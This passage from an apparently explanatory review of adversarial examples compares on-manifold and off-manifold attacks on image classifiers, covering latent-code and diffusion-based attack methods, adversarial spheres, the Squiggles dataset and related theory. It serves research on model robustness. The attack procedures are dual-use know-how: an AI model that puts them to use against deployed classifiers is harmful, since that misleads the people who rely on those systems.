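Buckner also says that adversarial images usually have no ground truth about what they "really" depict, because they are artificially generated. This seems too strong for perturbed photographs. Buckner holds that whether a right answer exists depends on where the data came from and why we want to classify them. The panda picture came from a camera pointed at a panda, so there is a right answer for somebody who wants to know what was in front of the camera. The claim fits static much better, since static didn't come from a camera pointed at anything.

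A third consideration, prominent on forums about AI risk, is what the classifier is for. Davis imagines an AI system that uses a learned function to judge whether actions are good and searches a huge number of possible actions for the highest-scoring ones. A function that is right on nearly all natural inputs may be badly wrong on the unnatural ones that such a search finds. In remarks from 2018 that Davis quotes, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce functions with "weird squiggles" that a powerful enough search would find and that more computing power alone would not remove. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that classifying all perturbed images correctly probably just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work.

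Christiano's reply assumes that someone can supply the correct labels. For photographs, a convenient shortcut is to assume that every image within a small distance of a labelled one has the same label. A commenter under Davis's post objected that no such shortcut exists for judging how good a situation is, and that asking people directly would be slow and might run into weaknesses in human judgement. For these judgements, the objection from undefined concepts becomes a reason for caution. If no fact settles which answers are right in some region, that is a reason to keep a powerful search out of it, and it gives no reassurance about the function guiding the search.

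### Which versions of the objection survive

The strong claim that no answer off the manifold can be wrong is false for slightly perturbed photographs. People label these photographs consistently, even when they can see the perturbation, and a realistic model of camera noise gives the same label without relying on human judgment. A network that labels a perturbed panda "gibbon" is using a different rule from the one people use.

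When the input is static or something similar, neither "robin" nor "centipede" is a better answer, so a network that prefers one over the other is not making a mistake. Its 99% confidence in "robin" is still wrong if that figure is read as the probability that the image shows a robin.

On the most interesting surviving version of the argument, the network's off-manifold answer is wrong, but the error may not reflect anything it learned from the data. Suppose a network keeps some of its starting weights after training, and a penalty shrinks those weights to zero in a copy. The two networks give identical answers on every natural image but different answers a fraction of a grey level away. Their rules differ, but both learned the same thing from the data, so the first network's errors are evidence only about its starting weights. One has to rule out this explanation for a given network before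 concluding from its off-manifold errors that it learned a wrong idea from the data. Transfer of adversarial examples between independently trained networks is the most direct evidence against the explanation, while smaller errors after a weight penalty would support it.

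## How are on-manifold adversarial examples found, and what do they show?

The objection that an adversarial example has no correct label does not apply to examples on the manifold. If a pen could have drawn a digit and people agree that it is an 8, a network that classifies it as a 3 has the wrong rule for 8s. Weights left over from random initialization can't explain the error either, because they matter only in directions in which the data never vary.

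Ordinary attacks rarely find on-manifold adversarial examples because nearly all the directions they can search lead off the manifold. Researchers therefore search only among the outputs of a generative model. This method is limited by the model's accuracy. For handwritten digits, the model may generate a shape that no one would write, or a 3 that is labeled as an 8.

### Searching among a generator's codes

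Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y as a changed version x̃ for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

Here f(x̃) is the label the classifier predicts for x̃, and p(y | x̃) is the probability under the data distribution that the label of x̃ is y. The first condition requires the classifier to be wrong. The second requires the true label to be unchanged, meaning that y is still the most probable label. These probabilities are defined only where the data distribution can produce x̃, which restricts the definition to points on the manifold. The definition doesn't limit the distance between x and x̃, whereas ordinary attacks limit how much the pixels can change.

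Nobody knows these probabilities for handwriting, so the team approximated the manifold of each class with a separate generative model. An encoder turns an image into a code of ten numbers, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. A third network learns to tell decoded images from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic drawings. Training also spreads the codes roughly like a standard normal distribution, so most of the numbers fall between −2 and 2. The attack then has three steps:

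1. Encode the image x with the encoder for its class, which gives a code z.
2. Add a small change ζ to the code, decode the result and show it to the classifier.
3. Improve ζ by projected gradient descent, as in an ordinary attack, but work the gradient back through the decoder as well as the classifier, and apply the budget η to the code instead of the pixels.

As a formula, the attacker looks for the ζ that will

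maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with |ζᵢ| ≤ η for every number i in the code.

Stutz and colleagues set η to 0.3, kept every code number between −2 and 2, and attacked 2,500 test images. For the FONTS letters, the program that draws them could also serve as a perfect decoder.

The changes are easy to describe in words, whereas an ordinary attack's pattern looks like random noise. On FONTS, the attack moved, tilted or resized the letter. Attacks that used learned decoders mostly changed stroke thickness or small details. For example, one handwritten 8 lost its tail, and one pullover lost its collar. Most people would presumably still see an 8 and a pullover. If a network no longer classifies the image as an 8 once the tail is gone, its rule for recognizing an 8 depends more on the tail than a person's does.

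### More training data removes these errors

To see what these errors depend on, Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. They measured each classifier's test error (the share of new images it gets wrong) and each attack's success rate (the share of correctly classified test images it turns into errors).

As the training set grew, the test error and the on-manifold success rate both fell. The relationship between them was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but less clear on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks. The same pattern appeared with other attacks and several network designs.

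They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. Such an example has non-zero probability under the data distribution, so it could have appeared in the test set, and the attack just finds it sooner. On this account, a network that fails on the tailless 8 has learned the ordinary concept incompletely, and more training examples would fix that.

A network with few test errors can still be easy to attack in this way, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the codes of a class follow a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions, and the classifier errs on every code that lies more than a distance t from the centre in one particular direction. If that direction involves all ten numbers equally, changing each number by 0.3 can move a code 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95 closer to the errors. With a test error of 10%, the errors start at t = 1.28, and the attack succeeds on about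 30% of the correctly classified images. With a test error of 1%, they start at t = 2.33, and it succeeds on about 7.5%. The success rate falls with the test error, as in the experiments, but stays well above it because the attack succeeds on every correctly classified image that has an error nearby.

Test error depends on how much of the manifold the network's errors cover. An attack's success rate depends on how many correctly classified images lie close to those errors. Two networks with equal test error could therefore have very different attack success rates, for example if one network's errors form a single clump and the other's are scattered across the manifold. Each on-manifold adversarial example can fairly be called a generalisation error, but the test error alone does not determine how many an attacker can find.

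The finding that the success of ordinary attacks doesn't depend on the amount of training data also needs some care. With one of the network designs, these attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error was, so the success rate could not show whether the network had become harder to attack. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues also compared the average size of the perturbations, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion. This makes it more likely that extra data of the usual kind does not affect off-manifold errors.

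If on-manifold examples are errors of ordinary learning, training on them should improve accuracy on ordinary test images. It did on FONTS, especially when training images were scarce. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoders were poorer. Replacing the learned decoder with a fixed set of shifts, tilts, rescalings and rotations, and again choosing the worst one for each image, restored the benefit on both datasets. Random changes to the codes did not have this effect. The search evidently finds gaps in what the network has learned, as long as the adversarial images are realistic enough.

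### Are they harder or easier to find than ordinary ones?

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples much harder to obtain than ordinary ones, but Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones on real datasets. If they are right, off-manifold weaknesses would be less central to adversarial vulnerability than most researchers assume.

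Xiao and colleagues approximated the manifold in two ways. The first was a generative model that takes the class label as an extra input, and they attacked its codes much as Stutz and colleagues had. The table gives accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Classifier | No attack | Attack on pixels | Attack on codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
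| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100, standard training | 67.3% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 50.9% | 27.3% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Among networks with standard training, the attack on codes is stronger than the attack on pixels only on the two CIFAR sets. On MNIST, the dataset closest to the handwriting that Stutz and colleagues studied, the attack on pixels is stronger, so the two papers agree there. The attack on codes is clearly stronger against adversarially trained networks, but those networks were trained against the same pixel attack used in the comparison.

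The budgets explain much of the remaining difference. On handwriting (EMNIST for Stutz and colleagues, MNIST for Xiao and colleagues), both teams allowed a change of 0.3 per pixel and used codes of ten numbers. But Xiao and colleagues allowed a change of 1 in the code, while Stutz and colleagues allowed 0.3. If that budget applies to each number separately, the attack in the calculation above reaches 3.16 units instead of 0.95. Against the same classifier, with a test error of 1%, its success rate would rise from 7.5% to about 80%.

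A change of 1 in a code can't be compared directly with a change of 0.3 in a pixel, so it is hard to say what it means for one attack to be stronger than the other when each has its own budget. If both are measured in pixels, an unrestricted attack with perfect search can never do worse than an on-manifold attack, because it can reach every image the on-manifold attack can reach within the same pixel distance. Some of the difficulty that Stutz and colleagues noticed comes from this restriction. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the restriction in terms of dimensions. If the code has k numbers, the attack can search a set of at most k dimensions. The paper's method adds the difference between two generated images to the original photograph, which doubles the limit to 2k, but the sum may no longer lie on the manifold.

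#### Attacks along principal components

Unlike the first, the second approximation in Xiao and colleagues measures both attacks in the same unit. It uses principal components, which are the directions in pixel space along which the images of a class vary, ranked from most variation to least. Xiao and colleagues took the first 500 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components as the manifold and the last 500 as the directions off it. A standard network was 12% accurate under attacks along the first 500 components and 22% accurate under attacks along the last 500. This is the main evidence for their claim, because both attacks had the same number of dimensions and the same maximum length.

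An unrestricted attack of that length left only 5.27%, however, so the most damaging perturbations combine directions from across the space. The last 500 components are also only a small sample of the off-manifold directions. A flat set of 500 dimensions has far more dimensions than the curved manifold that winds through it. If the manifold has 128 dimensions at some image, all of them inside this flat set, then by the chance formula of the first section, a random perturbation within the set still has 1 − 128/500, or about 74%, of its squared length off the manifold. With 26 dimensions, the highest nearest-neighbour estimate for CIFAR-10, it has 95%.

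The experiment therefore compares directions in which photographs vary a lot with directions in which they hardly vary. It shows that networks are more sensitive to changes in the high-variation directions, as one would expect if they learned their rules from that variation, but it doesn't show that images on the manifold are easier to turn into errors than images off it.

The same paper also found that training on one kind of example barely protects against the other. An MNIST network trained on pixel attacks kept 95.5% accuracy against them but only 15.5% against attacks on latent codes. A network trained on attacks on codes kept 96.8% against those and 2.1% against pixel attacks. Training on both kinds gave about 96% against each. Each network faced the same attacks with the same budgets, so the differences must come from the training. The two kinds of error therefore have largely separate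 causes, which fits the finding that extra data reduces on-manifold errors but not ordinary ones.

### Has the generator left the manifold?

An attack on latent codes searches only the images that the generator can produce. That set only approximates the true manifold, and the search is likely to succeed where the approximation is poor, because a classifier is likely to fail on malformed images too.

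Stutz and colleagues point to an irregular letter A among their own examples that does not strictly belong to the manifold, and say that most of their generated faces are not very realistic. Xiao and colleagues explain in an appendix that their generative model for CIFAR-10 was too weak, and that small changes to a code blurred the picture, so they chose a budget of only 0.1. The blurring makes the results harder to interpret on the one pair of datasets where the attack on codes beat the attack on pixels for standard networks, because some of those errors may be failures to recognise blurred pictures. Counting the errors after encoding and decoding each picture, without changing its code, would test this.

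The link between on-manifold success and test error does not prove that a given set of examples lies on the manifold. On CelebA, on-manifold attacks also succeeded less often as test error fell, even though the faces looked wrong. Evidently, a network that has learned more also handles malformed faces better.

Better generators reduce the problem. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) studies a generator that turns a starting point into an image by moving it gradually along a learned path. Eight random changes to one starting point all led to valid MNIST digits. The differences between the resulting images varied in only about 24 directions out of 784, mostly along the edges of strokes. The path had cancelled the part of each change that pointed off the manifold. However, the changes were random, and a deliberate search for weak points may find some that they missed.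 Even when the resulting image is a valid digit, it may be a different digit from the original.

Most recent attacks on photographs rely on diffusion models. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) identifies DiffAttack as the first and describes two variants. AdvDiff steers the generation of a new image towards the wrong class, and Diff-PGD repeatedly cleans the attacked photograph with a diffusion model during the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the diffusion process and changes only the compressed representation of the image, produced by the compressor that comes with such a model, on the grounds that its decoder tends to produce smooth, coherent changes. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) keeps the usual limit on pixel changes and uses a generative model to pull the attacked image back towards the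 manifold. Stronger generative models pull it closer but require more computation, so the attacker chooses how close to get.

To test whether attacked pictures look real, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 participants to judge whether ImageNet pictures had been modified. They tested three attacks that change colours and three based on diffusion models, and none produced images that passed as unmodified. The attacked pictures were compared with ordinary ImageNet pictures, with their odd lighting and low resolution, so they did not have to be good photographs to pass. If people can tell attacked pictures from ordinary ones, the two do not follow the same distribution. A picture that looks modified can still be on the manifold, though, since a real wall can have a strange colour.

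#### Records that nobody can check by eye

Generated table rows are harder to judge, because people can't tell by looking whether a census record is natural. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) attacked the codes of a generative model on six datasets and measured how far each attacked record's code lay from the bulk of the training codes. They counted records beyond a 95% threshold as outliers. On a dataset of phishing websites, an ordinary one-step attack, which changes the inputs directly as image attacks change pixels, fooled a simple network 94.6% of the time, but every attacked record was an outlier. The attack on codes succeeded 98% of the time, and 17.8% of its records were outliers. On census data, the attack on codes succeeded only 51% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the ordinary attack, but it produced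 fewer outliers (16.5% compared with 78.2%).

The quality of the generative model also limits which on-manifold errors an attack can find. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, the model reconstructed just 74% of the categorical entries correctly. Attacks that altered its latent codes succeeded in at most 18.1% of cases, while ordinary attacks succeeded in at least 87.8%. The low rate is probably due to the model's inability to generate the records on which the classifiers fail, rather than to a near absence of on-manifold errors.

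The outlier test can also miss strange records, because the encoder assigns a code to every record and can give a strange one an ordinary code. The test therefore detects unusual positions along the learned manifold much better than it detects distance from the manifold. On two of the six datasets, it found almost no outliers even among ordinary attacks, but this may only mean that the encoder discarded whatever was odd about them.

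### Has the true label changed?

A realistic image is an adversarial example only if the classifier mislabels it. A small step along the manifold can turn a 5 into a 6, and a network that then labels it "6" is correct.

Stutz and colleagues guard against this by training a separate decoder for each class. Everything that the decoder for 1s draws counts as a 1. That is not quite what their definition requires. A decoder for 1s draws images that are plausible given the label 1, so p(x̃ | 1) is reasonably high. The definition asks whether 1 is the most plausible label given the image. By Bayes' rule,

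p(1 | x̃) / p(7 | x̃) = [ p(x̃ | 1) · p(1) ] / [ p(x̃ | 7) · p(7) ].

Suppose one in 10,000 handwritten 1s has a certain long flag at the top, and one in 1,000 handwritten 7s looks just the same. The decoder for 1s may well generate this shape. If both digits are equally common, the shape is ten times as likely to be a 7 as a 1, so a classifier is right to label it a 7.

The same team also tried a single decoder for all classes, and reduced the budget to 0.1 to keep labels from changing. Some examples crossed into another class anyway, and training on them made the classifiers slightly worse than ordinary training did. Success rates still correlated with test error, so that correlation doesn't show that the examples kept their labels, or that they are realistic.

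He and colleagues do not condition on labels, because their attack does not aim at a particular wrong class. But an untargeted attack can change the true label too. If it alters someone's occupation and education in a census record, the person described may really belong in the other income group, and no one can tell from the record.

In some applications, the generator can hold the label fixed. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) attacks networks that draw a road map from a car's camera images. The method finds the code of a real driving scene, then searches nearby codes for shadows and road textures that cause errors in the predicted map. The road layout is a fixed input to the generator, so the correct map is known in advance, provided the generated images match that layout. Using a class-specific decoder requires the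 same assumption.

#### Asking people

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the assumption by using paid online workers as independent judges. Their generator draws a new image from a random code and a class label. The search then looks near that code for an image that the classifier puts in a different class from the label. Five workers labelled each image or said that it belonged to no class, and the majority decided. On real MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time, so the workers' judgement was reliable.

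The researchers generated 1,000 images per digit against each of two classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. People confirmed the intended label for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. The figure was between 81% and 97% for most digits, but only 48.3% and 57.3% for images meant as a 1. Without this human check, about half of the supposed errors on 1s would have been wrongly counted as classifier mistakes, when the generator had failed to produce the intended digit.

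Song and colleagues argued that such failures should be uncommon. For random linear functions with independent weights, they bound the average effect of a small change to every input, and the bound shrinks when there are fewer inputs and more outputs. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so a small change should disrupt the classifier before it disrupts the generator. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong, and trained networks do not have independent random weights. Xiao and colleagues observe that small changes to a code can change the image a lot. The results for the 1s suggest that the argument holds on average at best.

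The problem will probably also grow as classifiers improve, because a larger share of the disagreements found by searching a fixed generator's images will be the generator's mistakes. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class one time in 100, and a classifier mislabels one image in 100. Each model's errors account for about half of their disagreements on randomly generated images. If the classifier improves to one error in 1,000, the generator's errors account for about 91% of the disagreements.

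Song and colleagues report a success rate of 85.2% against an adversarially trained MNIST network, but this isn't comparable to the 10.4% that the best published pixel attack had reached. Their search restarts from new random codes until it finds an image that fools the network, and 85.2% is the share of those images whose label people confirmed. The 10.4% is the share of test images that an attacker could turn into errors. The experiment shows that the robust network makes many errors on recognisable digits, but it doesn't estimate how common such digits are.

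Some majority labels are also doubtful, since all five workers agreed on only about half of the images. The definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires only that the true label be the most probable, so an image that three people call a 4 and two call a 9 would qualify if the network said 9. Such an image would be weak evidence that the network's concept of a 4 differs from people's. Images that all five people label the same way and the network labels differently are much stronger evidence.

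The workers could also tell generated digits from real ones 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They spotted pixel attacks 88% to 93% of the time when the attack budgets were large enough to fool the classifiers as often as the generated digits did. Fazlija and colleagues criticise earlier studies with human raters, including this one, for lacking statistically sound tests of whether images look unmodified. This criticism applies more to the recognition rates than to the labels, because with a thousand images per digit, the share of confirmed labels has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

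Song and colleagues tested whether other classifiers shared the errors of the adversarially trained MNIST network. They showed five of them the images that had fooled the network and whose labels people had confirmed, and the five labelled between 77% and 95% of these images correctly. The same classifiers scored between 96% and 99.5% on ordinary digits, so the images were harder, but most of the errors were specific to the attacked network. All six classifiers had learned from the same standard digits, so those data were enough to teach the right answer for most of these images.

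## What happens when the manifold is known exactly?

When the data come from a formula, researchers can determine which points lie on the manifold and calculate the correct label of each one, including points that nobody has sampled. They can therefore check whether a generator has left the manifold or an attack has changed the true label. The FONTS letters met only part of this condition, because a program drew them but nobody recalculated a letter's label after changing it.

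Most of the evidence comes from two artificial datasets, one of points on two spheres and the other of drawings of curves. Networks made on-manifold errors on both, but the errors on the spheres were clear mistakes, while those on the curves were mostly borderline cases.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a network that classifies points in 500-dimensional space. Each point lies in a random direction from the origin, at a distance of either 1 or 1.3, and the distance determines its class. The manifold is therefore a pair of concentric spheres, and anyone can find a point's true label by measuring its distance from the origin.

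They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors using a modified projected gradient descent that rescaled the point to its original length after every step. This kept the point on its sphere, so its label stayed the same. The search did find errors, and the nearest one it found from a random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away. For comparison, the spheres are 0.3 apart, and the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

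These errors lie on the manifold and their correct labels are beyond dispute, so adversarial examples can't be exclusively off-manifold. But each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off the sphere and nearly every small perturbation runs along it. With photographs, most directions lead off the manifold. The spheres therefore test the effect of a high intrinsic dimension, but not of having many directions off the manifold. The intrinsic dimension clearly mattered, because the same search found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions (though a failed search doesn't prove that none exist).

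Chetan and Kwatra (2022), in *Distance Learner*, used spheres of 50 dimensions in a space of 500, a ratio closer to that of photographs. Their standard classifier also made no errors on random test points, but an attack that could leave the spheres found some. Since Gilmer and colleagues found no errors on spheres with so few dimensions, most of the weakness was probably off the manifold. Chetan and Kwatra reduced this weakness by placing extra training points at known distances from each sphere and training a network to predict those distances. This network was about as robust as an adversarially trained one.

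### Why rare errors can be close to almost everything

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every possible classifier of the spheres. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and let d be the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Then, approximately,

d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of μ = 1%, this number is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10.

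The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. By the same calculation as for random perturbations, a typical coordinate of a random unit vector in 500 dimensions is only about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, so nearly every point is within a few multiples of 0.045 of the equator. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a latitude of 78 degrees. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share reaches down to 6 degrees, which is close to almost all the other points. By a classical theorem of geometry, no other arrangement of the same amount of error is farther, on average, from the rest of the sphere than a cap.

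Even a large drop in the error rate therefore increases the distance d only modestly. Raising d from 0.10 to 0.21 requires the error rate to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues measured networks of three designs at various points in training, and all were near the limit.

The fully trained network, whose errors were too rare to measure, fell somewhat short of the theoretical limit. If its errors formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, the cap would cover about 3 in 100,000 of the inner sphere, and the 10 million test points there would have produced about 300 errors. They produced none, so the network's errors must be much rarer than that and spread more widely than a cap.

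### Right answers from a wrong rule

A simpler network shows what such a classifier has learned. Gilmer and colleagues built one whose neurons square their inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The z's are the input's coordinates along the axes of the ellipsoid, and the α's depend on the learned weights. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 α's were in this range, so the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres. After training on one million points, 325 of the 500 were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰.

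The model can classify random points correctly even when some α's are wrong, because a random point spreads its length over all 500 axes. The sum is then close to the average of the α's, and those that are too large cancel those that are too small. An attacker moves the point towards an axis with a wrong α, where the errors no longer cancel.

The correct concept here is length. The network learned a different quantity that agrees with length on almost every random point, so a rule can be wrong along most axes and still have a tiny error rate on the manifold. The same network could represent the correct rule, so its design did not cause the failure. When Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. Training minimises the average loss, which kept improving while some of the α's drifted out of range.

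Length may also be an unusually hard concept for neural networks to learn. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, studied a failure that Nagarajan and Kolter had discovered. Rescaling every training point to the other sphere can make a trained network misclassify all of them, although each rescaled point is an ordinary point of the manifold. The cause is clearest in a network of standard neurons without constant terms. Doubling its input doubles its output, so the output never changes sign along a line from the origin. Such a network can fit the training labels only by memorising directions. Rescaling a point to the other sphere changes its correct label but not its direction, so the network misclassifies it.

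Bachmann and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, more training data or a larger constant in the output layer removes this failure. They conclude that the failure comes from data in which only length matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets. The errors they studied differ from those Gilmer and colleagues found by searching, but both kinds are reasons to be careful about generalising from spheres.

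### Does the bound apply to photographs?

The proof needs points spread evenly over the whole sphere, which images are not. Gilmer and colleagues checked their bound against MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies as far from the rest as they could arrange. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for the errors of a real network with an error rate of 0.7%. The geometry of the digits would thus allow a classifier about five times as robust at roughly the same accuracy.

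Later work reached similar conclusions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that even on a high-dimensional sphere, a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small region. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates concentration from data samples and concludes that it is not the only cause of existing classifiers' weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory text, says that the sphere argument likely doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

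Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, compared the same images at several resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class took up an exponentially shrinking part of the space, which is the opposite of what the proofs of inevitability assume. Attacks still needed less and less distortion. High dimension does seem to make images easier to attack, but apparently for a different reason than on the spheres.

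### Curves that cross themselves

People can't see whether a list of 500 numbers has length 1 or 1.3, so the spheres task has no human concept to compare with the network's. Kindermans and Staats wanted a task that people can do and whose labels a computer can check. Each image in their Squiggles dataset is a 60-by-60-pixel greyscale drawing of a single curve, labelled by whether the curve crosses itself.

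A program turns a code into 100 points along a curve and shades each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point. A geometry library then checks whether the line through the points crosses itself. In the main version, the code has 1,200 numbers, which set the strength, frequency and phase of 300 waves. The 100 points fully determine the drawing, and each has two coordinates, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a 3,600-dimensional space.

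They trained a ResNet-34, a common type of image classifier, on about 66 million drawings, roughly 55 times the number of images in ImageNet, and showed it each drawing only once. The network labelled 98.75% of new drawings correctly, compared with 89.35% when trained on about 33,000 drawings and 97.95% when trained on two million. Kindermans and Staats also made a second family of curves from a different formula. Networks trained on either family scored above 97% on the other, so they had evidently learned something about crossings and not just features specific to one formula.

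#### Measuring how hard a drawing is

A drawing is objectively hard if a tiny change to the curve would change the correct answer. Kindermans and Staats measured this in the space of codes, where the true boundary exists. They pushed each code towards the other class at nine strengths, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recalculated the label each time. They took the smallest strength that flipped the label as the distance to the true boundary, although this is an upper limit because a better search might have found a shorter path. They chose the direction of the push using a network trained on the other family of curves, which reduced the risk that the measurement would share the tested network's mistakes.

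About 6% of all drawings were within the smallest distance of the boundary, compared with 53% of the drawings the network got wrong. Many of these mistakes involved crossings that are hard to spot.

The on-manifold attack searched the codes in the same way, but looked for errors made by the network under test. At its most effective strength, 0.075, it lowered accuracy from 98.75% to 94.8%. Larger changes did less damage because they often changed the true label as well, and a curve well past the boundary is easy to classify again. The errors it found were closer to the true boundary than typical drawings, though not as close as the network's ordinary mistakes. One would expect this if the attack mostly moves drawings into existing errors near the boundary. Kindermans and Staats judged the resulting drawings ambiguous and called such errors "excusable", but they relied on their own inspection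 and did not test human participants.

#### Why the errors on the spheres look worse

Every point on each sphere is equally far from the other class, so none is a borderline case, and closeness to the true boundary can't explain an error. Curves, by contrast, change gradually from not crossing to crossing, and a classifier with a good but imperfect rule will mostly fail on the cases in between. Kindermans and Staats point out that Gilmer et al. and Stutz et al. both assumed separate manifolds for the classes, which left them no boundary to measure distance from. Handwritten digits violate this assumption because some could be either a 1 or a 7.

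The two attacks also moved very different distances relative to the typical spacing between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so a step of 0.18 is 13% of that distance. Two random Squiggles codes are typically about 61 apart, so a step of 0.075 is about 0.1%. The attack on the spheres was local only relative to the distance between random points.

The networks' concepts differ in a corresponding way. The one-million-point network's rule for length was wrong along most axes, at points that should be easy to classify. The Squiggles network's rule for crossings was mostly right on the manifold but imprecise in borderline cases.

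### The same network under a pixel attack

An ordinary attack on the pixels, by contrast, lowered the same network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The perturbation had a total length of 0.15, which averages less than one grey level per pixel and is very hard to see. The misclassified drawings were no closer to the true boundary than drawings in general, and many of the crossings the network missed were obvious. Kindermans and Staats are confident that nearly all the attacked drawings lie off the manifold, because their program could not have drawn them.

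A network can therefore have a nearly correct concept of crossing for every drawing the program can produce and still fail on most of them after a change too small to see. Its off-manifold errors would be a poor predictor of how it handles new drawings, but they do show that its rule differs from a person's, since anyone can still see the crossing.

Kindermans and Staats next inflated the manifold by training a network on drawings with random noise added to every pixel. This raised accuracy under the same pixel attack to 92.84% and removed about 92% of the errors. Most of the remaining errors were again near the true boundary.

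Their noise typically had a length of 4.8 and, in 3,600 dimensions, almost never came near 0.15. The noisy training drawings therefore form a shell around the clean ones, and the attacked drawings sit in the hollow interior, where there were still no examples. Their description of the attacked drawings as lying well within the enlarged manifold is thus not quite accurate. The noise probably helped by teaching the network to ignore most changes to individual pixels, which works inside the shell too.

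#### Noise brings back the geometry of the spheres

Even after this training, a deliberate attack did far more harm than random noise of the same length. Kindermans and Staats partly explain the difference with a theorem used in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). If a classifier gets at least a share μ of images wrong when they have noise of size σ per pixel, then half of those noisy images are within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. The experiment used noise of size 0.08, so with an error rate of 1%, half of the noisy drawings would be less than 0.19 from an error, although the noise itself moved them by 4.8. This is the same argument as the one about polar caps, because noise in every pixel gives the manifold as many dimensions as there are pixels.

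The defence also weakened when Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 pixels on each side. The table compares attacks that change each pixel by the same average amount, so the total length of the change is 0.15 at the lower resolution and 0.30 at the higher one.

| Accuracy | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no attack | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Standard training, strongest attack on codes | 94.8% | 98.62% |
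| Noise training, attack on pixels | 92.84% | 88.52% |

Higher image resolution made the task easier on the manifold but harder off it. Doubling the resolution adds 10,800 pixels but no new ways for the curve to vary, so nearly all the added directions lead off the manifold.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved that a similar pattern holds for networks with one hidden layer. They placed clusters of low-dimensional data in a higher-dimensional space and varied the difference in dimension. A larger difference did not hurt accuracy on new data, but it reduced the size of the off-manifold perturbation needed to cause an error. In their model, each cluster has a random offset in the off-manifold directions. The network learns these offsets because they help it fit the labels, and an attacker can then exploit them. Leftover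 starting weights do not cause the weakness, because they fade if training runs to convergence.

### How far the results for curves carry over

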